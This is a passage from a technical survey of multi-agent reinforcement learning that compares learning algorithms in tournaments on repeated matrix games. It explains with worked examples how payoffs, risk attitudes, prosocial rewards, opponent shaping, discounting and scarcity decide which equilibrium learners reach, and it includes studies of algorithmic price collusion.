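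Q-learning still came first with an average of 0.714, followed by RVσ(t) with 0.710. Random play averaged 0.480. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, but both were significantly ahead of the other nine. Zawadzki and colleagues had assumed that newer algorithms designed for several agents would win.

Minimax-Q is designed to secure the payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent, but it fell short of that payoff in 28.9% of its runs. Q-learning, which isn't designed to secure it, fell short in only 1.8%. Minimax-Q may have fallen short more often because it plays too cautiously to learn the payoffs in the matrix.

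Q-learning was the best learner or statistically tied for best on 10 of the 13 game generators. On the other three (Grab the Dollar, Guess Two Thirds of the Average and the Minimum Effort Game), fictitious play and determined were both in the leading group. AWESOME and meta can each imitate those two learners, but neither matched them on Grab the Dollar.

Rewards fell with table size on five generators and rose on five others, so larger games were not harder in general. Dispersion games, for example, get easier with size because players with more actions to choose from can more easily avoid picking the same one.

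Results depended as much on the opponent as on the game. Q-learning and RVσ(t) were each among the best replies to eight of the eleven learners. But the only best reply to RVσ(t) was the determined algorithm, which does not learn. Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, shows how not adapting can help. A determined driver always goes straight. An adaptive partner learns to swerve, so the determined driver gets 5 a round and the partner gets 1. Two determined drivers crash every time and get 0.

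Most learners earned less against a copy of themselves than against others, but Q-learning earned more. AWESOME has a mechanism for reaching an equilibrium with a copy of itself, which almost always worked. Its rewards were still low because this implementation targeted the first equilibrium that a solver found, regardless of its rewards.

### Choosing a learner as a move

The average rewards from all these matches form an eleven-by-eleven payoff table, which defines what Zawadzki and colleagues call the algorithm game. In this game, two people each choose one of the eleven learners to play on their behalf. The payoff for choosing learner A against learner B is A's average reward in their matches. In an equilibrium, neither person would gain by choosing a different learner.

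They recomputed the game 10,000 times from random subsamples of the matches to see how much its equilibria depended on chance. In 90.2% of these resampled games, Q-learning against itself was an equilibrium. In the other 9.8%, the equilibrium paired Q-learning with the learner called "determined". These two learners earned nearly the same against a Q-learner, so a small change in the sample could put either one ahead. Random play and both versions of minimax-Q were always bad choices, because for each of them there was a single other learner that did better against every opponent.

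This is better evidence for Q-learning than its top average, because the average includes matches against opponents that nobody would sensibly choose, such as random play. An equilibrium depends on how a learner does against the learners that people would actually choose.

But the equilibrium holds only for these eleven algorithms and this mixture of games. When each of the 13 game generators was taken alone, determined against itself was an equilibrium on seven and Q-learning against itself on four. The dispersion games had 22 equilibria, and one generator had no significant equilibrium. The mixture was also fairly easy for learners, since 58.5% of the games had only one equilibrium when played once, which leaves less to coordinate on.

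A further limit of MALT is that Zawadzki and colleagues ran each match only once, although most of the learners involve chance. They chose this because, for a fixed amount of computing, adding new tables makes an overall average more accurate than repeating old ones does. As a result, the data provide little information about any particular pairing on any particular table.

The other limit is that Zawadzki and colleagues took most parameter settings from earlier papers and did not tune them. GIGA-WoLF's settings came from experiments ten times as long, whose author had chosen them to produce smooth curves. The published settings for RVσ(t) did so badly in early trials that Zawadzki and colleagues picked more aggressive ones by hand, and RVσ(t) then came second. Some of the gap between these two gradient learners may therefore come from the settings rather than the methods.

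### From first place to ninth

In *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy and Métivier (2010) ran a similar tournament in which M-Qubed, S and UCB took the top three places and Q-learning came ninth out of twelve. S keeps an aspiration level, repeats its last action if the payoff was above that level, and otherwise switches at random. UCB plays the action with the highest average payoff so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. M-Qubed combines several strategies and is described below.

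Their design differed from MALT's in almost every respect. They filled three-by-three tables with random payoffs between −9 and 9 because they considered this method free of human bias, though Nudelman and colleagues had warned against it. They counted every round instead of only the last tenth. They also left out AWESOME, minimax-Q and other algorithms that had already lost to Q-learning, and added new ones.

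Bouzy and Métivier attribute Q-learning's fall to the change of rivals, but their own follow-up experiments suggest that its settings also mattered. Their Q-learner used a learning rate of $1/t$ in round $t$, so by round 90,000 a new payoff had a weight of only 1/90,000 in its estimate. In MALT, the rate at that point was 1/100, which is 900 times as large. A learner with such a small rate can hardly react if its partner changes late in the match.

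With the rate fixed at 0.01, Q-learning finished fifth in a tournament where the original version finished eighth. A version that also remembered what both players did in the previous round came first, averaging 4.19 a round to M-Qubed's 4.05. Different versions of Q-learning can therefore finish at either end of the same kind of tournament.

The ranking also depended on the length of the matches. Fictitious play was among the top three after 100 rounds, but UCB, M-Qubed and S overtook it in longer matches. This helps explain why fictitious play came first in a 2007 comparison by Airiau, Saha and Sen. Bouzy and Métivier point out that the matches in that comparison lasted only a few hundred rounds.

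They also had to decide how much credit a learner should get for beating weak opponents. They removed the last-placed learner, deleted everyone's results against it, ranked the rest again and repeated this until one was left. This made the ranking steadier as matches got longer.

Restricting the payoffs changed the winner again. Exp3, a method designed for opponents that try to minimise its reward, came sixth on general tables but first both when the players received the same payoff and when their payoffs were opposed. Its lead on the common-payoff tables was tiny, 7.340 to M-Qubed's 7.318, and took 5,848 games to establish.

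Success on random tables also predicted performance poorly in some well-known games, where each algorithm played a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the improved Q-learner that had won the tournament averaged 2.5, where 3 was the best possible result and 2 the worst. M-Qubed and S both scored 3. In the climbing game, M-Qubed and S both reached the best cell, worth 11, while the improved Q-learner averaged 10.1. Both the partners and the tables differed from those in the tournament, but the result fits GAMUT's warning.

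### Learners built to compromise

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, present M-Qubed as a learner that can compromise without letting itself be exploited. It cannot see its partner's payoffs, so it doesn't know whether it is in a contest or a team task. It combines three tendencies:

- **Optimism:** it begins with high estimates for every action, so it keeps looking for a good outcome until experience has brought the estimates down.
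- **Best response:** it estimates the value of each action separately for each possible outcome of the previous round. This lets it learn how its own actions affect what the partner does next.
- **Caution:** it keeps track of its losses. As they approach a set limit, it moves towards the maximin strategy, which guarantees the highest payoff that a player can secure without any help.

To measure success across different games, they compare a learner's average payoff $v_{\text{avg}}$ with two benchmarks. One is the guaranteed payoff, $v_{\text{MM}}$. The other is the learner's payoff under the Nash bargaining solution, $v_{\text{NBS}}$, which is the outcome that maximises the product of both players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs. The level of compromise is

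$$\ell = \frac{v_{\text{avg}} - v_{\text{MM}} + 1}{v_{\text{NBS}} - v_{\text{MM}} + 1}$$

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. A player can guarantee itself 0.2, and the bargaining solution is mutual cooperation. Cooperating pairs therefore score 1, and defecting pairs score 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

M-Qubed scored close to 1 against copies of itself in nine of ten selected games. In the tenth, the fair solution is to take turns, and M-Qubed learned to do so reliably only when it could remember more than one round.

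M-Qubed had the highest average payoff in a tournament of 17 learners on twelve selected games, with matches of 300,000 rounds. It averaged 0.616 a round, ahead of Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning) at 0.600. M-Qubed also won the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its average there was only 0.301, so even the winner seems to have established lasting cooperation with few of its partners.

M-Qubed did worst where a player can profit by bullying. Battle of the Sexes, for example, has two good outcomes, and each player prefers a different one. M-Qubed came tenth in that game, scoring 0.800 to the leader's 0.941, because learners that kept playing for their favourite outcome usually got it. This fits the success of the algorithm called determined in MALT.

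Crandall and Goodrich then ran evolutionary tournaments. All learners started out equally common, and those that earned more became more common over 1,000 generations. As weak learners died out, the survivors increasingly played each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S came third in the ordinary tournament, just behind M-Qubed, but made up 98.6% of the population by the end of the evolutionary one. S cooperates with copies of itself, which helps it more as it becomes more common.

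On random constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, M-Qubed by contrast rose early and then declined. It began to take over the population by exploiting weak learners, but after about 100 generations few of them remained and it mostly faced strong gradient learners. It lost a little to each of them before its caution took effect, and by generation 1,000 it had all but disappeared. Yet M-Qubed came first in an ordinary tournament on the same kind of game. Conclusions about which learner will last therefore depend on whether weak learners remain in the population.

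M-Qubed won a tournament organised by its own designers, but Bouzy and Métivier, who had no stake in it, also ranked it first on general tables. Both teams found that it handles large tables less well. M-Qubed keeps a separate estimate for each action after each possible outcome of the previous round, which means 27 estimates with three actions per player and 27,000 with thirty.

The two tournaments agree less about the other learners. Exp3 won Bouzy and Métivier's common-payoff games but came eleventh out of sixteen in Crandall and Goodrich's. The entrants, table sizes and scoring rules all differed, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Scores in both tournaments were very close, so a small disadvantage could drop a learner many places.

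### Equal payoffs, different verdicts

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, who declined to name a best learner, used the smallest games. They tested all 78 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. In 57 of these, the players disagree about which outcome is best. The five learners' average payoffs in those 57 games were almost identical, between 3.01 and 3.04.

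The algorithms differed more in the outcomes they reached. CJAL, which learns how its partner's actions vary with its own, reached Pareto-optimal outcomes in 80.5% of plays and Nash equilibria in 84.7%. WoLF-PHC, a gradient learner that ignores its partner, reached Pareto-optimal outcomes in 76.4% and Nash equilibria in 90.5%. Nash-Q always plays its part of an equilibrium, but only 87.2% of its plays ended in one because its partner did not always play the matching part.

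MALT's results are consistent with this. Five learners tied for best on the generator that covers all two-by-two games. In games this small, a better learner may not be able to earn much more than a worse one.

The studies also differ on whether regret is a useful guide to payoff. In MALT, runs with lower regret usually had higher rewards, and Q-learning had the lowest average regret, at 0.008. But in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) found that when several learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma against S, those with higher regret earned substantially more. S responds to how well it is doing, so a learner that exploits it soon loses its cooperation. Regret doesn't account for this because it holds the partner's actions fixed.

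Crandall proposes a measure called disappointment, which compares the learner's payoff with what its best available strategy would have earned if the partner had responded to that strategy. Against tit-for-tat over 20 rounds, with the payoffs above, always cooperating earns 0.6 a round and always defecting earns 0.24:

| Strategy | Payoff | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
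| Always defect | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

A learner can't calculate its disappointment during a match, because that requires knowing how its partner would have reacted to different moves. Experimenters can calculate it afterwards by rerunning the match with the other strategy. Crandall also criticises earlier learners, including his own M-Qubed, for needing thousands of rounds to succeed even in simple games.

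Side by side, the designs look like this:

| Comparison | Learners | Tables | Rounds per match | Score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudelman and colleagues | 3 | 1,300 two-by-two tables from GAMUT | 100,000 | Last 10,000 rounds | None |
| Zawadzki and colleagues | 11 | 600 from GAMUT, 2 to 10 actions | 100,000 | Last 10,000 rounds | Q-learning, level with RVσ(t) |
| Bouzy and Métivier, main test | 12 | Random, 3 actions | 100,000 | All rounds, with elimination | M-Qubed |
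| Crandall and Goodrich | 17 | 12 selected; also 600 random, 2 to 5 actions | 300,000 | Average payoff; population share | M-Qubed |
| Albrecht and Ramamoorthy | 5 | All 78 two-by-two tables; also 500 random three-player tables | 100,000 on the two-by-two tables | Last 20% of rounds, several measures | None |

### Algorithm games in 2025 and 2026

Newer tournaments are larger, but their results still depend on which strategies enter. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) expanded the Prisoner's Dilemma contest to 272 strategies, and several that had originally ranked in the middle rose to the top.

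*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) also uses the algorithm game, to study whether pricing software will learn to keep prices high. Its market has two sellers, who each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 6. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the number of units it sells is 6 minus its price. If the prices are equal, the sellers share the sales.

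If both charge 3, each earns 4.5. If one seller drops to 2, it earns 8 and its rival earns nothing. If both charge 1, each earns 2.5, but neither can gain by changing its price. The sellers are in a social dilemma, although their cooperation comes at the customers' expense.

In this algorithm game, both sellers use Q-learning, and each seller's designer chooses three settings: the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor. With ten values for each, a designer has 1,000 options and there are a million pairings. Carissimo and colleagues simulated each pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and counted the profit from every round. They found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose the same settings and prices fluctuate slightly above the competitive level. Some other pairings kept prices high, but in each of these at least one designer could have earned more by changing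 settings. They conclude that software of this kind will collude only if the designers coordinate their choices.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, use a version in which each move combines a type of policy trained beforehand with a rule for adapting it during the match. Their result is less reassuring: when the sellers had equal costs, high prices were an equilibrium outcome for all three kinds of strategy they tested (Q-learning, UCB and language models). Q-learners colluded less when matches were shorter, when they began with pessimistic estimates, or when the sellers' costs differed.

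The results likely differ because learning reduces sellers' profits in only one study. Carissimo and colleagues' sellers start untrained and lose profit whenever they experiment. Luo and colleagues' sellers start with trained policies, some of them already collusive, and the training doesn't reduce their profits.

Luo and colleagues also found that UCB strategies colluded more strongly overall than Q-learning strategies, but that Q-learning with random starting estimates was a best response to most UCB strategies. A designer who expected a rival to use UCB would therefore often do better with Q-learning, even though two UCB sellers can do well together.

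## How do payoffs and learning rules decide which equilibrium is reached?

When a game has several equilibria, the one that a pair of learners settles on depends on the payoffs, where learning starts and how each learner chooses its next step. In small games, researchers can work out by hand why the pair reaches a particular equilibrium. Tournament rankings don't show this, because they compare learners by how much they earn.

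### One payoff in the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets h. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, so it is the better reply when p is above h/4.

Suppose two identical learners start by playing each action half the time, so that stag pays an average of 2. If h is 3, hare pays more, and each learner starts to hunt stag less often. This makes stag an even worse choice for the other, and both drift to hare. If h is 1, stag pays more and the same process runs the other way. The table follows a pair of simple gradient learners, which at each step change their probability of hunting stag by 0.1 × (4p − h):

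| Step | Probability of stag, h = 3 | Probability of stag, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Both columns use the same learning rule and starting point, so whether these learners look cooperative depends only on the payoff the designer chose for hare.

If one learner starts with a probability of choosing stag above h/4 and the other starts below it, they first move in opposite directions. Gradient learners that take small steps of equal size both end up choosing stag if the average of their starting probabilities is above h/4. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. Stag's basin covers 87.5% of all possible pairs of starting probabilities when h is 1, but only 12.5% when h is 3.

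An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in any other equilibrium. In a symmetric two-by-two game, it is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who plays each action half the time. Joint stag hunting is payoff-dominant for any h below 4, but joint hare hunting is risk-dominant once h is above 2. When h is between 2 and 4, learners that start by playing each action half the time reach the equilibrium that is worse for both. Random errors over very long runs can also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

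A designer can even change which equilibrium the learners reach without changing the payoffs in either one. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, fixed the payoff for joint hunting at 2 and the payoff for foraging at 1, and varied only the payoff for hunting alone, which nobody does in either equilibrium. If a lone hunter gets 0, hunting is the better choice when the partner hunts more than half the time. If a lone hunter loses 4, the partner has to hunt more than five-sixths of the time.

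A tiny change in payoffs can change which equilibrium is selected when two equilibria are nearly tied. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give the example of two agents that must choose the same action. They earn 1 each if both choose the first action and α each if both choose the second. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both select the first action if α is 0.99 and the second if it is 1.01. A learner that estimates payoffs from experience and then calculates an equilibrium may therefore keep changing its choice as its estimates shift. Gonzales and colleagues suspect that this is why a learner of this kind did poorly in Overcooked, where two cooks have to keep to one division of labour for many steps.

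### The trap in common-payoff games

Learners can also miss the best outcome when they all receive the same reward. Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) introduced two games that show this, the climbing game and the penalty game.

The best cell of the climbing game pays 11, but learners with randomly acting partners start by choosing the combination that pays 5. How far they climb from there depends on how much they keep exploring. Suppose each learner picks one of its three actions at random in a share ε of the rounds. The column player can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching from C to B, but B costs both players 30 whenever the row player happens to try C. Allowing for this, B averages 6 − 11.67ε and C averages 5 − 3.33ε, so switching is worthwhile only if ε is below 12%. The same calculation for the row player's next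 switch gives a limit of about 8%:

| Exploration rate | Where the learners stop (row, column) | Payoff without exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 12% | A, C | 5 |
| 8% to 12% | A, B | 6 |
| Below 8% | B, B | 7 |

They don't reach 11 from this starting point at any exploration rate. But if they had started at the best cell, they would have stayed there even while acting at random half the time. The best equilibrium is stable but hard to reach. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this problem as relative overgeneralisation, where agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions have higher average payoffs when the partner chooses arbitrarily.

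In the penalty game, both players again receive the number in the cell, and k is zero or negative:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | k | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 10 | 0 | k |

Two cells are best, so the players also have to agree on one. Against a random partner, A and C each average (10 + k)/3, while B averages 2/3. B therefore looks best once k is below −8.

The results in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) fit this calculation. With k at 0, all four methods earned 250 per episode, or 10 in each of 25 rounds. With k at −25, three of them earned only 50, or 2 per round, and lowering k to −100 made no difference. The fourth method, which used optimistic updates, earned 250 at every value of k tested. It also earned the maximum of 275 in the climbing game, where the others earned 150 to 175.

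An optimistic learner gives less weight to results that are worse than expected, because its partner's exploration may have caused them. This works well in a team task, but it could hurt the learner in a mixed-motive game, where a bad result may mean that the partner has learned to defect.

Giving learners more information during training does not necessarily help them reach a better equilibrium. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares critics, the parts of learners that estimate future reward, using either one agent's information or every agent's. In a version of the climbing game, learners with either kind of critic ended at the same inferior pair of actions. Both kinds estimate an action's value given the partner's current behaviour, so on average they change the policy in the same direction. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test whether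 learners can escape a poor equilibrium.

### Aversion to risk

A learner's attitude to risk can move the boundary in the Stag Hunt while the payoffs stay the same. One measure that Gonzales and colleagues discuss values an uncertain payoff $u$ at

$$-\frac{1}{a}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-a u}\right]$$

where a larger $a$ means more aversion to risk. When $a$ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. When $a$ is very large, it is close to the worst possible payoff. With h = 2, a learner that uses this measure prefers stag only if its partner hunts stag with a probability above $1/(1 + e^{-2a})$. This threshold is 50% for a learner that ignores risk, 73% for $a = 0.5$ and 88% for $a = 1$.

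Gonzales and colleagues used these payoffs in a Stag Hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hare, with a team return near 20, while the least risk-averse pairs settled on stag, with a return near 60. When the researchers made one partner act unpredictably, the hare pairs kept a larger share of their original return, but a stag pair could lose half its return and still earn more than a hare pair.

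When the payoff for hare is h = 2, stag and hare have the same expected payoff against a partner that plays each action half the time. Small influences can then push the learners toward either action, so the experiment doesn't show how much risk aversion would prevent cooperation if the payoff for hare were lower.

### Rewards that count the partner's gains

Peysakhovich and Lerer instead changed what the learner maximises. A prosocial agent $i$ with partner $j$ maximises

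$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two agents' rewards. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha = 1/2$ gives both rewards equal weight. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and h, this lowers the agent's threshold for hunting stag from h/4 to (1 − α)h/4, because the agent now counts what its partner loses by hunting alone.

With h = 3 and α = 1/2, the threshold falls from 75% to 37.5%. For the gradient learners described above, the share of starting points that lead to stag changes as follows:

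| Pair | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | 12.5% |
| One prosocial, one selfish | 38% |
| Both prosocial | 72% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction for joint hunting. A designer who controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's own payoff can therefore do better by making it prosocial. In their experiments with a two-player payoff table, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two.

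One agent's influence can be weaker in a larger group, depending on how the agents are connected. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested five agents that each played the Stag Hunt with their neighbours in a network. When four agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five hunted stag. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

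They also tested a game in which five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determines the project's success. The players coordinated poorly on the highest effort, even when all five were prosocial. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 helps only if the other four all choose 5. If they choose at random at the start of learning, the chance of this is 1 in 1,296.

In grid worlds, the effect of a prosocial agent also depended on how easily agents found the cooperative behaviour by chance, which varies with the map's design. One prosocial agent helped in a game where both agents gained if either waited for plants to ripen, but helped little in a game where two agents had to step on a moving stag at the same time.

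In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosocial agent that gives both players' payoffs equal weight always cooperates. A selfish partner therefore learns to defect and earns 5 a round, while the prosocial agent earns 0.

### Shaping what the partner learns

Researchers use the term opponent shaping for methods like LOLA, the opponent-aware learner from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues derive its update in four steps:

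1. Calculate the direction in which the agent's own return rises if the opponent's policy stays fixed: $\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$.
2. Predict the opponent's next learning step, assuming that the opponent is a naive learner: $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$.
3. Estimate how that step would change the agent's own return: $(\Delta\theta_2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$.
4. Calculate how the agent can alter the opponent's step by changing its own policy, and add the result to the ordinary update:

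$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

$\delta$ is the size of the agent's own step, and $\eta$ is the assumed size of the opponent's step. The last term is large if a change in the opponent's policy would help the agent a lot and the agent can strongly affect the opponent's incentive to make that change.

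In the Stag Hunt, each agent needs only one parameter, its probability of hunting stag. If these probabilities are $x$ and $y$, the first agent's ordinary gradient is $4y - h$, and the shaping term adds $16\eta x$. With $h = 3$ and both probabilities at one half, the ordinary gradient is $-1$, which moves the agent towards hare. With $\eta = 0.2$, the shaping term adds 1.6, so the total is 0.6 and the agent moves towards stag, because hunting stag more often gives its partner a reason to do the same.

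In Foerster and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff for that round by 1, whatever its partner does. If the agents could not remember earlier rounds, neither could affect the other's incentive to cooperate, and the shaping term would be zero. With memory, an agent can cooperate more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. The partner then gains by cooperating and learns to do so more. The shaping term can thus lead selfish learners towards tit-for-tat.

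In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, the share of LOLA pairs that ended with something like tit-for-tat fell from 81% to 66% when the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled play. The share for naive pairs was about 20% in both cases.

The researchers also paired LOLA learners with naive ones. The table gives the row learner's average payoff per round, where −1 is mutual cooperation and −2 is mutual defection:

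| | Against naive | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more against either opponent, so a designer choosing between these two methods would always choose it. A more elaborate version that assumed its opponent was using LOLA gained no advantage from looking further ahead, earning −1.17 against a LOLA learner.

But LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong whenever two LOLA learners meet. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, by Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, shows that the method can produce "arrogant" behaviour. *COLA* (2022) describes the problem as agents assuming they can shape their opponents without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

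In Chicken, this can lead two LOLA learners to crash every time. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, policies without memory and η = 0.2, it happens whatever their starting points. Each learner goes straight more often because a naive opponent would respond by learning to swerve, but its opponent is doing the same. They earn 0 each, although either could earn 1 by swerving, so crashing is not an equilibrium of the game. *LOQA* (2024) summarises two attempted repairs: Stable Opponent Shaping blends LOLA with a more stable rule, and COLA tries to remove the inconsistency in what the agents assume about each other.

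### Entering the right basin

An earlier theorem shows that ordinary gradient learners converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it, but not which equilibrium they reach from other starting points. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how likely a learner is to enter the basin of a chosen equilibrium within a fixed number of steps.

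They study Meta-MAPG, a method that looks several learning steps ahead. It adds two terms to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's policy affects its own later learning, and the peer-learning term accounts for how it affects the other agents' learning. They trained learners with each combination of terms from 100 random starts and counted how often they ended up cooperating:

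| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With 100 starts, the 95% confidence intervals for the Stag Hunt overlap slightly, but a second test, on a grid of 441 starting points, gives stronger evidence. In that test, 72 points that usually led to hare under the ordinary gradient usually led to stag under Meta-MAPG, and none changed in the other direction. Most of the 72 were near the boundary between the two basins. Making the ordinary learner's steps as large as Meta-MAPG's did not produce the same gain.

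The peer-learning term is generally not zero at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can pull the learners slightly away from one they have reached. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching it off once the learners have entered the right basin. This made little difference in the Stag Hunt, where 42.5% of runs ended in cooperation with the switch and 41.25% without it.

Their mathematical result also requires the peer-learning term to point towards the chosen equilibrium. It does in the Stag Hunt, but in the Chicken example shaping can also push learners towards a worse outcome.

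The evidence from larger domains is weak. In an Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, learners with only the peer-learning term had the highest average return, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But one of the 25 runs scored 117, which accounts for almost all of that average, and the median was zero for every method. In the three particle-world tasks, the methods performed about equally.

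Agents that can communicate can select an equilibrium more directly. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), agents try out policies at random and signal either "content" or "discontent". An agent always signals discontent if it could gain by changing its own policy. Otherwise, it signals content with a probability that rises with its payoff. The agents then adopt the combination of policies that most often led all of them to signal content.

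In the Stag Hunt with h = 3, one setting of this rule makes both agents signal that they are content every time they hunt stag together, but only a quarter of the times they both hunt hare. They therefore choose stag even though hare is risk-dominant. This result depends on every agent following the signalling rule, which a designer can ensure in a team of robots but not among competitors.

### The same learners at different payoffs

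The formulas above make it possible to compare several kinds of learner in the same Stag Hunt. Both agents start at one half, and only the payoff for hare changes:

| Pair of learners | Reaches stag if h is below |
|---|---|
| Both risk-averse ($a = 0.5$) | About 1.1 |
| Both selfish and risk-neutral | 2 |
| One prosocial ($\alpha = 1/2$), one selfish | 2.7 |
| Both LOLA ($\eta = 0.1$) | 2.8 |
| Both prosocial ($\alpha = 1/2$) | 4 |

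At h = 1, all five pairs would hunt stag, so a test would show no difference between the methods. At h = 2.5, the LOLA pair would hunt stag but the ordinary selfish learners would not. At h = 3.5, only the fully prosocial pair would hunt stag. Whether two methods differ in a test may therefore depend on the payoffs the researcher chose.

Testing a range of payoffs helps only if the range includes values near the thresholds. In the penalty game, Papoudakis and colleagues tested k at 0, −25, −50, −75 and −100. The calculated threshold for learners that start at random is −8, so four of the five values lie below it and none is close.

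Researchers also need to report how many runs reached each equilibrium. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that training runs can reach different equilibria even with identical settings. If h is 3 and half the pairs settle on stag, the average payoff is 3.5, which no pair actually earns.

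## How do space, time, scarcity and observation change the outcome?

Two domains with the same payoff table can have different equilibria. If agents seldom meet, the threat of retaliation deters them less, and if they can't see who defected, they don't know whom to punish. Other features of a domain don't change its equilibria but make one kind of behaviour much easier to learn.

### How often agents meet

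In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest threat available is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect forever. If both players use it, a player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, worth $R/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player that defects gets T once and P in every round after that. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \geq T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

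With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5 for any threat to keep both players cooperating in every round. Below that, no threat is severe enough, because a player can always secure at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by defecting.

In a grid world, agents discount every step but may go many steps without meeting. Suppose two agents play this Prisoner's Dilemma whenever they meet and earn nothing in between. With a per-step discount of 0.99, the default that both Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues used, the discount from one meeting to the next is 0.99 raised to the number of steps between them:

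| Steps between meetings | Discount between meetings | Can both cooperate every time? | Can they take turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 0.605 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.366 | No | Yes |
| 150 | 0.221 | No | No |

Steady cooperation is an equilibrium only if agents meet at least once every 68 steps. Enlarging the map so that they meet every 100 steps instead of every 50 removes this equilibrium, even if the rewards stay the same.

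The last column describes a weaker arrangement, in which the players alternate between exploiting and being exploited, and both defect forever if anyone skips a turn. The exploited player gets 0 now and 5 at the next meeting. Alternating beats permanent defection if the discount factor between meetings is at least 0.25, which allows gaps of up to 137 steps.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a known final round removes cooperation even between very patient players. Both defect in the last round because no later round can be affected. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. If the game instead has a 10% chance of ending after each meeting, the discount factor between meetings is only multiplied by 0.9. For meetings 50 steps apart, this gives 0.545, which is still high enough to sustain cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation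 can survive a known final round because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of a single round.

Learners have to discover by trial, rather than by reasoning backwards like this, that late defection earns a higher reward, and they may not discover it. For example, Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in a game of exactly 100 rounds.

### Scarcity and the cost of conflict

The discount condition assumes that defection brings an immediate gain and a later loss. In Gathering, the order is reversed, because an agent has to stop picking apples to chase, aim at and shoot a rival before it can have the apples to itself.

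Suppose an agent in Gathering gives up 5 apples now to attack a rival and gains 10 extra apples about 50 steps later. At a per-step discount of 0.99, the later apples are worth 6.1 now, which is more than the 5 it gave up, but at 0.98 they are worth only 3.6, so the agent does better not to attack. These numbers are invented, but Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017. Agents that valued the future more defected more readily, both in Gathering and in the hunting game Wolfpack. The exception was a Gathering map with so many apples that one agent could not keep up with them, where even patient agents had no reason to attack.

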